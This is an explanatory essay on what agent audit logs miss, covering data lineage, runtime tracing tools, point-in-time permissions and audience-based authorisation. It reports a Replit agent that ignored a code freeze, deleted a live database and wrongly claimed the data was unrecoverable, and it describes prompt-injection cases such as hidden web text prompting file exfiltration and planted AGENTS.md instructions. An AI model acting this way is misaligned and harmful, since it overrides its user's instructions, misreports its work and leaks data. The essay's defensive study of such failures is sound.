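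Sadalage and Chandrasekaran's own example also shows how easily a convention gets lost in code. In it, a firm's fiscal year starts in February, so its third quarter runs from August to October. Their query for third-quarter revenue is supposed to use the fiscal dates, but it covers 1 July to 30 September, the ordinary calendar quarter. The sample definition behind the query includes a formula for revenue but no fiscal calendar. The query would run without an error and return a believable number for the wrong three months.

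### Why written rules don't finish the job

A firm could correct those dates quickly. A rule that is correct as written poses a more lasting problem, because somebody has to apply it to cases its author didn't foresee. *Documents and professional practice* (Heath and Luff, 2009), a reply to Garfinkel's chapter, opens with a passage from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about regulating conduct in advance through general standards. Hart thought that anyone who tries this is handicapped in two ways, because we don't know all the facts that will come up and we haven't settled what we want in situations we have never imagined.

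Suppose finance writes a rule against sharing an open quarter's figures outside the firm. The rule's author may not have known that the distributor's staff read the sales channel, and the rule's purpose may not settle whether it forbids posting the figures there. If finance wanted to keep results from investors before publication, sharing them with a trusted distributor hardly matters. But if the aim was to stop business partners from relying on numbers that later change, the distributor is the kind of reader the rule was meant to exclude. Finance may never have chosen between these aims, because no earlier case required it to.

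The firm could add an exception for the distributor, but someone would have to interpret it if the distributor got a new owner or a draft contained staff costs. Written rules are still useful. A rule can handle the cases its author foresaw, which may be nearly all of them, and a log that records which rule applied gives the reviewer a much better starting point. But the remaining cases are likely to be the disputed ones, which are the ones that reach a reviewer.

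Sadalage and Chandrasekaran accept part of this. They want each declared rule to link to the policy passage it came from, so that software can send the rule to a person for checking when the passage changes. Software can easily detect the edit, but they say that deciding whether it makes the rule wrong requires judgement, which a mechanical comparison of the two versions can't provide.

Garfinkel noticed a harder case, in which a small change in the clinic's procedures could alter what the terms on its printed forms meant without changing their wording. The manager's firm would have the same problem with a rule about "internal channels". When someone added the distributor's staff to the sales channel, the rule either stopped applying to that channel or began to permit disclosures to another company. No document changed, so no link would have triggered a check.

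The agreement with the distributor is even harder to capture, because there is no document to extract a rule from. The two companies may prefer to leave it unwritten, since either can end an informal arrangement more easily than a formal commitment.

### Queries that ran and answered a different question

An agent that doesn't know an organisation's conventions can also do the wrong thing even when every step succeeds. In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) studied how often this happens when an agent turns a plain-English question into a database query. They call it a formative study, meaning an early one intended to find out what kinds of failure exist.

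The researchers used bank records from a public benchmark called BIRD, data on traffic collisions in New York City, and anonymised personnel data from a business. They wrote 250 requests of the sort an analyst might receive and kept the 236 that the data could answer. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote and ran a query for each. It had access to the table structure, column descriptions, summary statistics and sample values, but no guidance about the field or the organisation.

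Mahmud and Kandogan then inspected every query and its result. They counted a failure only if the query was valid, ran successfully and expressed a different idea from the one in the request. By that standard, 153 of the 236 queries (65 per cent) failed. They sorted the failures into five types.

| What went wrong | Share of failures | Example of a request | What the query computed |
|---|---|---|---|
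| A comparison became a fixed cut-off | 28% | Unusually large withdrawals | Withdrawals above 10,000 |
| A pattern over time became a single observation | 26% | Recurring overdrafts | Any balance below zero |
| A guess replaced an official definition | 19% | Reportable transactions | Transactions above 50,000 |
| A column stood for something it doesn't measure | 14% | Most demanding jobs | Jobs that appear most often |
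| The arithmetic didn't fit the quantity | 13% | Highest fatality rate | Highest number of deaths |

Two further checks used requests that other people had written for BIRD. The agent failed on 19 of 31 financial requests and on 88 of the 130 difficult ones for which it produced a working query. So the high failure rate doesn't seem to come only from how Mahmud and Kandogan worded their own requests.

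The 65 per cent figure still calls for caution. Mahmud and Kandogan made the judgements themselves and report no check by independent judges. Some of their preferred answers are also open to dispute. They suggest defining unusually large withdrawals as those more than two standard deviations above the average, but that is also a convention, and a bank's fraud team might use another. They calculate the fatality rate by dividing deaths by collisions, but a road engineer might divide by the number of vehicles. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, and the study does not show how a newer one would do.

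Most of the failures also didn't depend on knowledge private to one organisation. For example, no inside knowledge is needed to see that a count isn't a rate. The official-definition type is the closest to organisational conventions, and it made up 19 per cent of the 153 failures, which is about 29 failures, or 12 per cent of all the requests.

The study measured what information the agent lacked rather than what a log reviewer would need, but it is relevant to logs because the 153 failures it selected were all queries that ran successfully. A log with a result field would have marked them as successes, along with the 83 correct queries. If the log included the query text, a reviewer could see the cut-off of 50,000, but could not tell that it was wrong without the official threshold, which the agent also lacked.

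### A code freeze that the agent ignored

Software teams have a convention called a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, often because a release is near or something has gone wrong. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs events for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming service. By his account, posted on X at the time, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission.

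The agent ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told Lemkin he couldn't get the data back, but he found that he could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable.

If the database kept a log like the manager's five lines, it would have shown an account with valid credentials running a command that succeeded. A reviewer who knew the database held live data would be alarmed. Without that knowledge, the command could look routine, because developers often wipe and rebuild a database while an application is still being built, and Lemkin's had existed for only a few days. A database log also has no field to record the freeze, which made even a harmless change improper.

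The transcript would have settled much of this, because Lemkin had typed his instructions to the agent. That makes his case easier than the distributor's, whose agreement exists only in people's memories. But even a written freeze leaves room for interpretation. Many teams allow urgent repairs during one if somebody in charge agrees. In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent said afterwards that it had seen empty query results and panicked. A model's later account of its own motives is weak evidence of why it acted, but a reviewer who accepted it would have to ask whether this freeze had an exception for emergencies. Lemkin's instruction to ask first suggests that the agent should at least have asked him before acting.

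Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and announcing a mode in which the agent can plan without changing code. Both measures limit the damage an agent can do, but neither records the freeze in the log. A change to the development database would therefore leave the same entry during a freeze as at any other time.

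## Data lineage: where the information behind an action came from

A reviewer who knows all the firm's customs, including what the distributor may see, still needs to know where the information in report.docx came from to decide whether the 09:16 post was proper.

Suppose the report gives the northern region's sales per pound of staff cost as £14.0. The region has two salespeople and made £420,000 of sales. One sheet of Q4_sales.xlsx lists its staff budget as £30,000, a figure the whole team has seen. The pay table shows that the two salespeople actually earned £29,900. Either staff cost gives 14.0 after rounding. If the agent used the budget, the result reveals nothing about anyone's pay. If it used the pay table, either salesperson could divide the sales by 14, subtract their own pay and work out the other's to within about £100.

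### One number, two possible sources

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such records, *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a number. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, so the term covers both the manager and the AI agent.

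In this vocabulary, the two readings of the manager's morning look like this:

```
Both readings
  used(agent_run, sales_sheet)
  used(agent_run, budget_sheet)
  used(agent_run, pay_table)
  wasGeneratedBy(north_ratio, agent_run)
  wasAssociatedWith(agent_run, office_agent)
  actedOnBehalfOf(office_agent, sales_manager)
  wasDerivedFrom(north_ratio, sales_sheet)

Harmless reading only
  wasDerivedFrom(north_ratio, budget_sheet)

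Leak only
  wasDerivedFrom(north_ratio, pay_table)
```

A reviewer could write most of the upper lines from good service logs. The dispute is about the last two lines, which no log of reads and writes contains.

When an agent reads A and B and then writes C, C doesn't necessarily depend on both. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint while producing the picture, but we wouldn't normally say that the picture derives from it. Derivation requires a chain of use and production, but the earlier thing must also have influenced the later one. The standard doesn't specify how to establish that influence. W3C's companion list of inferences that software may draw includes one from a derivation to a production and a use, but none in the reverse direction.

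The necessary condition is still useful because it can show that an agent did not leak data. If the manager's agent had done the pay review in a separate run, with its own memory and files, and the firm had a complete record of what each run used, a reviewer could see that no path led from the pay table to the sales report. The reviewer could then rule out the leak without knowing how the model works. But the agent did both tasks in one run, so the path exists.

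### How a language model mixes its inputs

In conventional data processing, it is fairly easy to trace which data influenced a result. Anyone who reads a database query that divides the sales column by the budget column can see which inputs it uses. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe OpenLineage, an open format for recording which datasets each run of a job read and wrote and, optionally, which columns fed which. They apply it to a small data-cleaning job, and the resulting graph shows that the clean table came from the raw one through a step that filled in missing values. A later user can therefore find out that six values in the clean table are estimates.

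A language model has no equivalent of the query text. It computes each piece of its answer from everything in its context window, so in principle any of that material can affect any part of the answer. If the budget and the pay table were both in the window when the model wrote "14.0", no line of code shows which one it used. It may have used both, perhaps by checking the budget figure against the pay table. The pay table could also have affected the report without supplying a number, for instance if the salaries in it led the model to call the northern team "good value".

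Agents often do arithmetic by writing and running a short program. If the program opens the budget sheet and divides by the right cell, a reviewer can trace the number as easily as in a database. But if the model typed 30000 into the program itself, the reviewer still has to find out where the model got 30000.

Darapaneni and colleagues recommend recording four things for each generated answer: the prompt, the retrieved material, the prompt template and the model's configuration. For retrieved material, the record should show which passages the software fetched, which documents they came from, how closely each matched the query and which access filter applied. This would be a good record of what the model was given, but in W3C's terms it is a record of use, and it would list both the budget and the pay table.

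They also propose estimating how well the retrieved material supports an answer and whether it contained what the answer needed. A simple rule then sorts wrong answers into failures of retrieval and failures of generation. In a simulation of 600 wrong answers with planted causes, the rule attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation, left 34 undecided, and matched the planted cause 91 per cent of the time. That may help an engineer decide which component to repair, but it doesn't show which source an answer came from. The budget and the pay table both support "14.0", so a perfect support score would fit either one.

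### What the software reports and what the machine does

So far the reviewer has relied on service logs and the agent software's own records. The operating system of the agent's machine can also record which programs started, which files they opened and which network addresses they contacted.

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) uses the term "semantic-runtime observability gap" for the difference between what the agent software reports and what the operating system records. The agent software may report a command that never ran, and a program the agent started may open files that no tool call mentioned. The operating system can record that a process (a running program) opened a file, but not which request, or which of several agents, caused it.

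Suppose the manager's agent had copied the workbook and the pay table to its own machine and run a script to build the report. The agent's trace might show only that the script ran successfully, while the operating system's record would show that it opened both files. A reviewer with both records would know that the script had access to pay data, but would first have to match the process in the operating system's record to the script in the trace. This is easy with one agent on a quiet machine, but may not be when several agents run similar commands at the same time.

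Three recent systems join the two accounts in different ways.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a facility for running small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the Linux operating system. It reads the agent's messages to and from the model just before encryption and just after decryption, and records what the agent's processes do. It links a model's response to a system event if the process descends from the agent, if the event follows within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if a file name, address or command in the response reappears in the event. A second language model then checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour.

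Zheng and colleagues write that these clues together "definitively establish causal relationships", which seems too strong. Two agents that read the same file within half a second would produce overlapping clues, and the paper doesn't report how often the links are wrong.

**ExecWeave** is more cautious. It takes the agent's side from the agent software's own reports and the machine's side from periodic snapshots of running processes and network connections, along with notices of file changes. An optional component tries to match each reported command with the process that carried it out. For a command s, let K(s) be the set of observed processes that started at about the right time and look compatible. The rule is:

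φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and φ(s) = ⊥ otherwise

Here ⊥ means that ExecWeave draws no link. If two processes fit, it doesn't choose the closer one, and it labels any link it does draw as inferred, not causal. Wong and Chen argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit unknown, because it can blame one agent for what another did. A reviewer who sees "unknown" knows that the source still has to be found. In the manager's case, a record that wrongly traced the ratio to the pay table could get the manager fired, and one that wrongly traced it to the budget could end an inquiry into a real leak.

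The argument is strongest when somebody will act on the record without checking it. A security team that examines every alert might prefer a guess to no answer. The value of an abstaining system also depends on how often it abstains in ordinary work, which Wong and Chen don't report.

Their tests also show that the rule can fail. When they removed the true process from the data and left one similar process, ExecWeave could wrongly link the command to that process because it was the only candidate. They call this false uniqueness. It could happen in practice because snapshots miss short-lived processes. A process that lasted about 16 milliseconds appeared in 18 of 30 runs when ExecWeave took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 when it took one every 500 milliseconds.

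**AgentLoupe** (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels things as the agent touches them, so that nobody has to match records later. It also uses eBPF to read the agent's exchanges with the model. When a new prompt starts, it gives the process a numbered label. Any program the process starts inherits the label, as does any file it writes. A process that later opens the file picks up the label too, even if the agent stopped running days before. Network connections carry labels in the same way.

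In one test, an attacker had an agent leave a script on the machine and schedule it to run every hour. The system's scheduler later ran the script, so the new process didn't descend from the agent, and it started far outside AgentSight's half-second window. AgentLoupe connected the process to the agent through the label on the script file. Bao and colleagues infer from AgentSight's design that it would have missed this connection. They don't report running AgentSight on this attack, and they list such direct comparisons as future work.

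| | AgentSight | ExecWeave | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's side | Decrypted model traffic | Reports from the agent software | Decrypted model traffic |
| Machine's side | System calls by the agent and its descendants | Snapshots and file notices, or system-call tracing on Linux | System calls by any process that touches a labelled resource |
| How it joins them | Descent, timing and matching text | A link only if exactly one process fits | Labels that pass between processes, files and connections |
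| Tests | Three case studies | Staged matching cases, timing tests and one real agent run | Two case studies |
| Accuracy | No rate given | No rate given | No rate given |
| Added running time | 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% | 409%, 85% and 62% | 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7% |
| Main blind spots | Delayed actions and processes outside the agent's family | Short-lived processes and remote services | Labels that spread too far or get lost |

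The running times are not directly comparable because the papers timed different kinds of work. Zheng and colleagues and Bao and colleagues both timed a coding agent on whole jobs, where it spends much of its time waiting for the model. Wong and Chen timed programs that only wrote files and started processes. Their shortest took 0.09 seconds without ExecWeave and 0.47 with it, so startup time probably accounts for part of the 409 per cent overhead. Wong and Chen still consider the overhead substantial, and even their longest program went from about four seconds to nearly seven.

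The comparison between AgentSight and AgentLoupe is fairer, because Bao and colleagues ran both on the same machine. AgentSight added 4.5, 2.5 and 1.7 per cent to running times. One job ran 0.1 per cent faster under AgentLoupe with its labels switched off than with no monitoring, so differences of about a percentage point may be noise. Carrying the labels added the most overhead when the agent compiled software, nearly eight percentage points, although the paper's text describes compilation as the task that keeps this overhead low.

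None of the three would establish where "14.0" came from. AgentLoupe's labels identify the exchange with the model that led to an action, and the manager's two requests might not get separate labels, since five exchanges belonged to one chain in the scheduled-script test. If they did get separate labels, and the agent had saved the pay table to a file during the pay review, AgentLoupe would probably record that the sales task later opened that file. But the label would apply to the whole file, and a process that opened the file and ignored its contents would look the same as one that copied from it. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can spread to things the agent's action didn't influence, and that they haven't measured how often this happens. Wong and Chen warn that a file access and a network connection in the same run don't prove that data flowed from one to the other.

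All three also work best when the agent's activity takes place on one machine. In the original five log lines, the pay table is in an HR service on another machine. The agent's operating system would record a connection to that service, but not what the service did in response.

### Instructions have a lineage too

Lineage also matters for prompt injection, because a reviewer who can't trace a planted instruction to its source will tend to assume the user wanted the resulting action.

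Zheng and colleagues staged such an attack. They asked an agent to download and build a piece of software. The project's instructions referred the agent to a web page with hidden text, which led it to send a system file to an outside server as though this were part of the build. A log of the user's account would show a user sending out a system file. AgentSight recorded 521 events and condensed them to 37, starting with the visit to the web page, and its second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting the task. AgentSight's clues connect the model's response to the transfer, but they don't connect the web page to the response, because that step happened inside the model. A human could easily infer the missing connection here, since the agent did what the hidden text told it to do. An instruction that only nudged the agent towards one supplier over another would be much harder to spot.

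The information behind an action can also come from an earlier session. In the other test by Bao and colleagues, an agent wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing guidance that coding agents read when they start. A user later opened a new session and made an ordinary request, and the agent ran an unrelated command. The second session's records alone would make the command look like a response to that user. The label on the file linked it to the earlier session. A reviewer would still need to find out why the agent wrote the instruction, which may have come from the earlier session's user or from another document.

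Summaries make it harder to trace where an instruction came from. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a public grievance office in India where several agents handle complaints for a revenue official. Somebody hides an instruction to pay a refund of 5,000 rupees in an attachment. One agent summarises the file, and the next receives the refund as a line in the summary, with no sign that it came from the attachment rather than the official. They propose that every message between agents carry a header listing the originating agent, the instruction's source type, the number of handoffs so far and the delegation token. The header has to stay with the content through each summary. According to the book, neither the Model Context Protocol nor A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, includes such a header, so each firm would have to add its own.

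The header would work well for a message that passes on one instruction. But a summary usually blends the official's request with material from the file, and the model that writes it doesn't record which sentence came from where. Software could mark the whole message as containing retrieved material, but in an office where agents read attachments all day, nearly every message would have that mark.

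### An eight-stage record

The header is part of a design that Darapaneni and colleagues call decision–action lineage. It traces a task through eight stages, from its source data to its consequences, and specifies the minimum fields for each stage.

| Stage | Minimum fields | In the manager's case |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Dataset, version, basis of consent | The workbook and the pay table |
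| Retrieval | Passages, their ranks, the access filter | What the agent read from each |
| Inference | Model and version, prompt version, estimated support | The model that wrote the report |
| Recommendation | Source of the instruction, hash of the reasoning | The manager's request, or text in a file |
| Decision | Who adopted it, what override existed, result of any approval check | Nobody approved the post |
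| Action | Tool, permission, token, value, reversibility | The post to the sales channel |
| Effect | What changed, for whom, whether anyone can undo it | The channel's members can read the report |
| Feedback | Outcome, what the agent stored, any use in retraining | Perhaps a complaint, or a saved note |

A hash is a short code computed from a text. A reviewer can use it to check whether a stored copy has changed, but not to reconstruct the reasoning. The design uses hashes partly because storing the full content creates privacy risks.

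This record covers far more than the five log lines, and its instruction-source field addresses the problem of hidden instructions. But it has no field that links a number in the output to a specific input. For "14.0", the first two stages would list the budget and the pay table, the third would identify the model, and the reviewer still could not tell which of the two derivations produced the number.

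When one agent passes work to another, the record gains an extra entry that distinguishes the authority the receiving agent was to have from the authority it got. The rule is that a handoff can narrow authority but never widen it. If Aₖ is the set of rights held after k handoffs, then Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ Aₖ, and the software grants only those requested rights that the sender already holds. In the refund example, the entry for the third handoff includes:

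| | Requested | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Land records | Land records |
| Tools | Issue refund, update status | Update status |
| Actions | Pay up to 5,000 rupees, update | Update |

The refund fails because the sending agent had no right to make payments and so couldn't pass one on. If the log listed only granted rights, the handoff would look normal. When it also lists requested rights, a reviewer can see that something in the chain tried to get the right to make payments. The entry also records that the instruction came from retrieved content. Darapaneni and colleagues regard a request for a right that the chain never held as the characteristic sign of an instruction from outside.

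A gap between requested and granted authority is better treated as a reason to investigate. In the paper's model of delegation, other causes of an excessive request include a misread goal and a developer who asked for broad rights for convenience. The model assumes, for illustration, that 8 per cent of handoffs request too much. The chance of at least one such request in k handoffs is 1 − 0.92ᵏ, which is 22 per cent for three handoffs and 49 per cent for eight, so reviewers of chains of eight would see the warning in about half of all tasks. They would also miss attacks that stay within the agent's existing rights. The manager's agent could already open the pay table, so a hidden instruction to read it would leave requested and granted authority identical.

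In that situation the reviewer depends on the instruction-source field, but the book's sample code records the source as "principal" whenever a request arrives without a stated one. An instruction that lost its header on the way from a spreadsheet would therefore be recorded as the manager's own, whereas Wong and Chen's approach would leave its source as unknown.

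## Security context: what was permitted, for what purpose and to whom

Suppose the reviewer traces "14.0" and finds that the agent took the staff cost from the pay table. The manager's account could open that table and post to the sales channel, and all five log lines end in "ok". Whether anyone did anything wrong depends on what the firm allowed that morning, and "ok" records only a small part of that.

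### Four meanings of "allowed"

On the 09:07 line, "ok" means the HR system found the manager's account on its access list and returned the table. HR had given the manager access only for the pay review, but the system checks only the account. Someone who says the agent was "allowed" to use the pay table could mean any of four things.

| Claim | What would settle it | Reading the table for the pay review | Using it in the sales summary |
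|---|---|---|---|
| The account had technical permission | The HR system's access list | Yes | Yes |
| Policy permitted the act | The firm's rules on pay data and AI agents | Yes, if agents may handle pay data | No, if pay data must stay out of team channels |
| The principal wanted it | The manager's instructions | Yes | Probably not |
| The purpose covered it | The terms on which HR gave access | Yes | No |

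Only the first claim reaches the log, and its answer is the same for both uses.

Some of the claims can be true while others are false in other cases too. If the manager had asked for staff costs from the pay table, the principal would have wanted the act, but HR's purpose still wouldn't have covered it. An agent that deleted the manager's old drafts to tidy up might break no rule and still do something the manager never wanted. A logged refusal can also mislead, because if HR approved access on Monday but nobody updated the access list until Wednesday, the log would show a proper request on Tuesday as denied.

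American courts have had to separate technical permission from purpose. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to search a police database for a licence plate. His login was valid, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that he had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law. *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) explains that the act covers people who take information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who use permitted access for an improper purpose. The sergeant had still misused the database, and a firm would want to know if one of its managers did something similar.

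A firm could set up its HR system to require a purpose with every request and record it. But the agent would supply that purpose, so it would be no more reliable than a task label supplied by the agent's own software.

### Permission as it stood at the time

Permissions change, often between an action and its review. The manager's case might run like this:

```
1 Dec           HR opens the pay table to the manager until 31 Jan
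15 Jan  09:07   the agent reads the table
15 Jan  11:30   HR labels the table "no AI agents"
31 Jan          the manager's access ends
20 Apr          a reviewer opens the log
```

A reviewer who checks the current settings in April will find that the manager's account has no access and that the label forbids agents. The read will look like two breaches, although it broke neither rule when it happened. If the firm had instead relaxed its rules in March, an improper read in January would look permitted.

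To avoid this, the firm has to keep the settings as they stood at 09:07.

| What to keep | What the reviewer can then find out |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Which rules applied |
| Token scope and expiry | What the agent could do with the pass it presented, and until when |
| Approvals, with name, date and purpose | Who agreed, and to what |
| Sensitivity label | Whether the table carried a warning |
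| End date of the access | Whether HR's grant was still running |

The log can record the policy's version number instead of the full text, as long as the firm keeps old versions of the policy and can show when each one applied.

Token details matter because a token can remain valid after the permission behind it is withdrawn. Suppose HR had withdrawn the manager's access at 09:05, but the agent held an hour-long token issued at 08:50. Unless the HR system checked its access list again, the read at 09:07 would still have succeeded. A reviewer would need both the time of issue and the time of withdrawal to see that the read marked "ok" happened two minutes after the manager lost access.

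### Instructions that outlive their purpose

A running agent can also continue to carry out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the problems of controlling AI. It calls for a named person to answer for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out.

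Suppose the manager had told the agent in December to refresh the pay comparison every Monday. The review ends in January, but nobody cancels the instruction. If the access HR granted has an end date, the agent's first request in February fails and somebody may notice. Otherwise, the agent opens the pay table every Monday for months, and each log entry looks like the one before. Even in a log that linked each read to the right request, the reads would look appropriate because the manager did ask for them.

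An expiry date on the access doesn't fully solve this, because the manager may need the table again for another reason. HR would then renew the access, and the old instruction would take effect again. The instruction therefore needs its own record of who gave it, for what purpose, when it expires and who last confirmed it. This record matters more when staff change. An agent that works through the manager's account will probably stop when the manager leaves and the firm closes the account, but an agent with its own account may keep acting for a manager who no longer works there.

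### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses authority it holds for one party while serving another. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler. The compiler could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the system's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records.

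The operating system had checked the compiler's permission correctly. But the compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and nothing in its request showed which one it was using.

The manager's agent could make the same mistake if it also answered questions in the sales channel. A colleague might ask what the northern team costs, and the agent would look it up in the pay table using the manager's access. The HR system would log the manager's account and the result "ok". An outsider who plants instructions in a spreadsheet exploits the same weakness.

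Hardy's remedy was to send the permission with the request. The user would give the compiler permission to write to one file, and the compiler would use that permission, instead of its own, to write the debugging output. Similarly, the agent could use the colleague's permissions when answering the colleague, so it couldn't open the pay table. This works when the two requests come from people with different permissions, but it doesn't distinguish between the manager's two tasks, because both come with the manager's permissions.

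### Who reads the result

The manager may read the pay table, but that doesn't mean the sales team may read what the manager read. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, contextual integrity, explains why. She argued in 2004 that people who share information expect it to flow in ways that suit the setting in which they shared it, and don't generally expect it to stay secret. For example, a doctor may pass a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

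The later version of the theory describes a flow of information by five features: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it moves.

| | HR to the manager | The agent to the sales channel |
|---|---|---|
| About | The sales staff | The sales staff |
| Sender | HR | The manager, through the agent |
| Recipient | The manager | Everyone in the channel, including two employees of the distributor |
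| Kind | Pay | Pay, or a figure that gives it away |
| Terms | In confidence, for the pay review | None that HR or the staff agreed to |

Both flows carry information about the same people, but only the first is proper. A sensitivity label that only describes the data in the pay table can't express all of this. The norms also include unwritten customs, such as letting the distributor see draft sales figures. They can change, too. Nissenbaum treats a break with them as a warning that calls for a justification, but a new flow may serve the setting better than the old one.

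Agent products often ignore who will receive the agent's answer. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) gives an example from the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel using the officer's own credentials. A junior analyst asks it for the third-quarter compensation budget. The agent uses the officer's access to retrieve budgets, pay plans and executives' salaries, then answers in the channel, where everyone can see the chief executive's salary.

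Kolhe proposes that the system work out the audience before it fetches anything. If P(m) is the set of records that member m of channel C may open, an agent answering in C could fetch only

⋂ P(m), taken over every m in C

which is the set of records that every member may open. In the Slack example, the agent would never receive the salaries. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells products of this kind, and gives no test results.

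The article also cites four serious vulnerabilities from 2025 as signs of the same fault, but they resemble it only loosely. In three of them, an attacker got the software to send data to a server outside the company. A list of channel members would not have included that server, so the system would have needed a separate check on destinations. The fourth was on the software company ServiceNow's platform, where an attacker could impersonate a user with only an email address. According to Kolhe, the platform failed to check who was making the request.

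The proposal would stop the manager's agent from fetching pay data to answer a question in the sales channel. But in the original case, the agent read the table at 09:07 for a review that only the manager would see, so the system would have allowed the read. The agent posted the report nine minutes later. To prevent that, the system would also have to check what the agent carried from one task to the other.

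Access is also an imperfect guide to who should receive information. The distributor's employees can't open the firm's sales files, so Kolhe's rule would block the drafts they have received for six years. The rule would also let an agent post a count of a colleague's sick days if everyone in the sales team could open the leave calendar, though the colleague could reasonably object. The rule is a sensible default for pay data, but it can't replace a judgement about who should receive what.

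A reviewer needs to know who was in the channel at 09:16, whatever rule a firm adopts. The log line records only the channel's name, and the channel's membership may have changed by April.

### An agent and its behavioural twin

If permissions are missing from the log, a reviewer cannot reliably infer them from how a program behaves. Canale and Soulis (2026) explain why in *Detecting Shadow AI*, and test part of the argument. They studied how a firm can find AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. Such use seems to be common. In a 2025 global survey that they cite, 44 per cent of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies.

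The study describes a running program p by two sets of facts. Its behaviour β(p) includes which programs it starts and the number and timing of its connections. Its identity ι(p) includes the name of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if they have the same behaviour, β(a) = β(b), but different identities, ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that uses only behaviour must give f(a) = f(b). If a is an agent and b isn't, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags its twin. Canale and Soulis call this result trivial and say its triviality is the point.

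To test it, they wrote twelve artificial agents. One was a Python script that kept a connection open to Anthropic's API. Every five seconds, it contacted the API and ran a harmless shell command. The script used an invalid key, so no model ever answered. A second agent used the same script but contacted an index of Python software packages instead.

The nine harmless workloads were three twins, five ordinary programming jobs, and one job that an earlier version of the detector had wrongly flagged. Every program ran on the same Windows computer, five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's. The table gives the results for the ordinary user, counting a program as flagged if the detector flagged it in most runs.

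| Detector | Evidence used | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | Twins flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | A scripting program with a secure connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Broad behavioural rule | Any program with a secure connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent Detector | Behaviour together with identity | 12 | 0 | 0 |

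The researchers who tested Agent Detector also built it, and they acknowledge that its perfect score overstates its reliability. It found two of the twelve agents in only three of the five runs, and it found eleven of the twelve when run with administrator's rights. The researchers had also corrected the tool after seeing some of the test cases. Each test scanned an agent within seconds of its start, whereas the tool is meant to scan once an hour. When they scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that connected only occasionally, the tool detected it 15 times. In separate tests it missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux system running on the same computer, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary.

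The experiment therefore shows only that these two behavioural rules can't tell an agent from its twin. A better behavioural rule might succeed. Canale and Soulis note that language models send their answers in a distinctive rhythm, and their rules ignored it.

Their claim about authorisation is stronger and doesn't depend on the experiment. They write that whether a tool is authorised is "a property of identity and policy, not of behaviour". Two employees might run the same commercial agent on the same kind of task when only one of their departments has approved it. The programs behave alike and contact the same service, so even their identities match. Only the firm's decision distinguishes them, and no detector can find that decision in the programs. Agent Detector instead looks up each tool in a list of approved ones that the firm supplies, and every report includes the version of the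 catalogue containing that list. A reviewer could therefore check whether a tool had approval on the day of the scan, if the firm kept the old catalogues.

Approval of a tool is also weak evidence that a particular use of it was permitted. If the manager's agent were on the firm's list, Agent Detector would mark it as approved no matter what task it used the pay table for.

### When the user says yes and the site says no

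In the manager's case, one firm sets all the rules. But when an agent visits another company's website, the user and the site's owner may disagree about whether to let it in. Amazon has been suing Perplexity, the AI company that makes the Comet browser, over such a disagreement since November 2025.

Comet has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray, the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. All contact with Amazon goes through the user's browser. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in the short text that a browser sends to tell websites what it is. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*,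 Amazon alleges that Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. If so, Amazon's log of such a visit would look much like that of a customer shopping without the assistant.

The customer wanted the purchase and the login worked, but Amazon's policy forbade the agent. Amazon argued that this made the access unlawful under the CFAA and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, a district court found that Amazon would probably win. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports that the court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. The court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued, but the appeal court soon suspended it.

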